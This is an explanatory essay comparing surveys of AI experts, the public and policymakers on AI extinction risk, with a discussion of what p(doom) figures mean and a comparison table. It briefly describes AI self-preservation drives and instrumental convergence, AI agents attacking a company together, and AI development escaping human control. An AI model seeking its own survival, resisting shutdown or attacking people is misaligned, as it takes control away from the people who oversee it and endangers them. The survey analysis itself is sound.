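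### What divides the experts

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people who work on or study machine learning, and 111 took part. Of these, 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated", while 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, since the two figures add up to 120 percent. Their position is close to that of a Republican who thinks the companies exaggerate but still wants guardrails.

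The experts' answers fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control, and they tended to think that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Others expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. The first group knew less about safety research. Of all the experts, 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. Instrumental convergence is the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival.

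Field takes this to mean that safety researchers should explain their basic ideas better. That may help, but the causation could also run the other way, because people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. Similarly, people who know the most astrological terms probably believe in astrology more than average, but that isn't evidence that astrology is true. The most worried experts also knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship program that Field belonged to.

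The survey therefore can't show that reading more would change skeptical experts' minds, but it does show that many experts have never studied the arguments they accept or dismiss. A legislator who quotes an eminent engineer on extinction, whatever the engineer's view, should ask whether that engineer has worked on the question.

### What a p(doom) of 10 percent means

Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. His estimate describes how strongly he believed this would happen. Someone with a p(doom) of 10 percent considers the disaster about as likely as drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten. An airline's accident rate, by contrast, is measured by counting millions of flights. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complains that the number "sounds scientific" when no data lie behind it, and she is right that it deserves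 no extra authority for being a number.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* explains that inside an AI lab, a 10 percent estimate of catastrophe can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. To outsiders, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe. The comparison fairly reflects how much risk people will accept, but Hubinger's estimate rested mostly on arguments rather than the test data Boeing would have.

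A p(doom) is meaningless without an outcome and a deadline, and both are easily lost in reporting. Shendruk gives Hubinger's deadline as 2030, but Hubinger said "within the next decade". Axios mentions Dario Amodei's 25 percent alongside Hubinger's figure, but Amodei was estimating the chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean that everyone dies.

Two people can also give the same number but hold different beliefs. One may think superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2036 and, if it arrives, a 50 percent chance of killing everybody. The other may be certain it will arrive by then and think it has a 10 percent chance of killing everybody. Both have a p(doom) of 10 percent for the decade. A skeptic should argue with the first about how fast AI is progressing and with the second about whether people can control it.

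Experience won't settle the matter quickly, and a catastrophe might leave no one to learn from it. Suppose a legislator finds two forecasters equally credible, one who gives catastrophe a 10 percent chance in the next ten years and one who gives it 1 percent. If no catastrophe occurs in that time, her confidence in the second forecaster should rise only from 50 to 52 percent by Bayes' rule.

People also handle small probabilities badly. AI Impacts mentions a 2023 experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which some respondents saw examples of rare events, such as the one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. Grace replies that she knows of only one such result, and that someone who meant one in a million would more naturally write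 0 or 1 percent than 5 percent.

An unreliable estimate of the risk can still be useful if the legislator tries other estimates too. In the earlier worked example, if the chance that the danger is real is 10 percent, waiting is better when the disaster would cost less than 46 times as much as the rule. If the chance is 1 percent, that limit rises to 496 times. She therefore needs to know which percentage is closer to the truth if the disaster would cost 100 times as much as the rule, but if it would cost thousands of times as much, she should act in either case.

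### The public as a third group

The American public is more worried about AI than the people who study it. In 2024 the Pew Research Center put the same questions to American adults and to about 1,000 AI experts. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* reports that 51 percent of the public were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 15 percent of the experts. Among specific concerns, the gap was widest on jobs, which worried 56 percent of the public and 25 percent of the experts. The two groups were about equally worried about inaccurate information (66 and 70 percent) and bias (55 percent of each).

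Among both experts and the public, more people feared that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. In the public, 55 percent of Republicans and 64 percent of Democrats feared too little regulation. Most people in both groups had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, which is consistent with Rep. Patronis's view. Most also had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly, which runs against Speaker Johnson's view. Sixty percent of experts at universities distrusted the companies, compared with 39 percent of those at private firms.

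Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters about 18 possible harms, from privacy violations to the collapse of civilization. Both groups thought the existential harms much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but more damaging if they happened. The same pattern reconciles the two big surveys of researchers. Overall, voters rated the harms as more likely and worse than the experts did, and more of them wanted to slow AI down. More than half of each group wanted international bodies to manage the risks, and only about 26 percent of voters and 15 percent of experts would leave that to technology companies. Only 1.5 percent of the 8,000 experts invited took part, so their views may be unusual.

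Experts and the public may disagree about values as well as facts. In *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), 119 academic experts and 1,110 members of the public rated 71 possible effects of AI. In judging whether an effect was good or bad overall, the public gave its risks half as much weight as its benefits, while the experts gave its risks a third as much weight. A legislator could accept everything the experts say about the facts and still weigh risks against benefits as his voters do.

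In October 2025, 53 percent of 1,770 American adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). After Jacob Coxon's resignation, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two thirds saw a moderate risk. Few people who gave it a 5 percent chance would call it "somewhat likely", so the typical American seems to put the danger well above the typical researcher. But answering a poll commits people to nothing, and people who really expected humanity's destruction would probably demand more than most Americans do. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it.

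### Policymakers and researchers, item by item

No published study seems to have asked legislators and AI researchers the same questions. Baobao Zhang, one of the political scientists who worked on the survey of local officials, also worked on *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which compared 524 machine learning researchers with the public, but these were separate studies several years apart. The table shows the most similar questions side by side.

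| Question | Policymakers | Researchers | Is the comparison safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is human extinction? | National security practitioners, 2026: most said below 1 percent within 50 years (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) | AI authors, 2023: median 5 percent, with no deadline (Grace and colleagues) | No. The researchers' question included severe disempowerment |
| When will AI match people at everything? | National security practitioners, 2026: median 2032 (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) | AI authors, 2023: an even chance by 2047 (Grace and colleagues) | No. AI advanced a great deal between the surveys, and the definitions differ |
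| Will AI do more harm than good? | Local officials, 2023: 55 percent expected a negative effect up to 2100 (Hatz and colleagues) | AI authors, 2024: 9 percent said risks outweigh benefits (O'Donovan and colleagues) | Only roughly. The dates are close, but the wording differs |
| Will AI spread false information? | Local officials, 2022–23: 69 percent expected more of it by 2050 (Hatz and colleagues) | AI experts, 2024: 70 percent were highly concerned (Pew Research Center) | No. One is a forecast and the other a feeling |
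| Are the risks exaggerated or manageable? | State legislators, 2021–22: 27 percent said they would not be too hard to address (Jacobson and colleagues) | AI experts, 2025: 43 percent said catastrophic risks are overstated (Field) | No. The legislators were asked about social and ethical risks, before ChatGPT |

### Are legislators less worried than researchers?

How policymakers compare with researchers depends on the question. Local officials were far more pessimistic than researchers about AI's overall effect, and closer to the public. Question wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, although researchers chose to work on AI and are bound to view it more favorably.

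Policymakers do seem less worried about the very worst outcomes. Only 26 percent of the national security practitioners gave at least a 10 percent chance to an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people by 2050. Between 38 and 51 percent of the AI Impacts respondents gave at least that chance to something as bad as extinction, which should be less likely than the deaths of 10 million. Part of the difference may be that the practitioners had a deadline and most of the researchers did not. But the researchers' median was still 5 percent when the question set a limit of 100 years, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

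They were at least as worried about some risks. In the same survey, 70 percent said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons development. Mauro reports that Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told the launch event that this was more agreement than Hopkins usually hears from people who build biological AI models or have worked in laboratories. This is one specialist's impression, but it is the opposite of the usual picture, in which scientists are alarmed and officials are complacent.

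This evidence reveals little about Congress, since few of the practitioners had worked there and local officials decide very little about frontier AI. Claims that members of Congress are more or less worried than researchers are based on what a few dozen members have told reporters.

### Do researchers show that the risks are overstated?

Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99 percent is far above what almost any of his colleagues would give, and Hubinger's is also well above the typical researcher's. If a 5 percent risk were spread evenly over 100 years, the risk in the first decade would be about 0.5 percent, a twentieth of Hubinger's estimate. Researchers may not think the risk is spread evenly, but a legislator would be right to say that the September warnings went beyond the typical view in the field in 2023.

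This doesn't give him grounds for a claim as strong as Trump's "hoax". A risk of 0.5 percent in a decade is still five times the one in a thousand that Justice Stevens used as an example of a significant risk. Grace and colleagues also found broad agreement that research on reducing AI's risks deserved a higher priority, including among people who disagreed about whether AI should advance faster or slower.

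The researchers who gave these odds in 2023, and those who answered the UCL team in 2024, did so before hundreds of AI agents had attacked a company together. Some people who had worked more closely with recent models sounded more worried. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. Because they chose to sign, their views can't be taken as typical of their colleagues', and the statement gives no odds. Until somebody repeats the 2023 questions, nobody can say whether the typical researcher has also become more worried.
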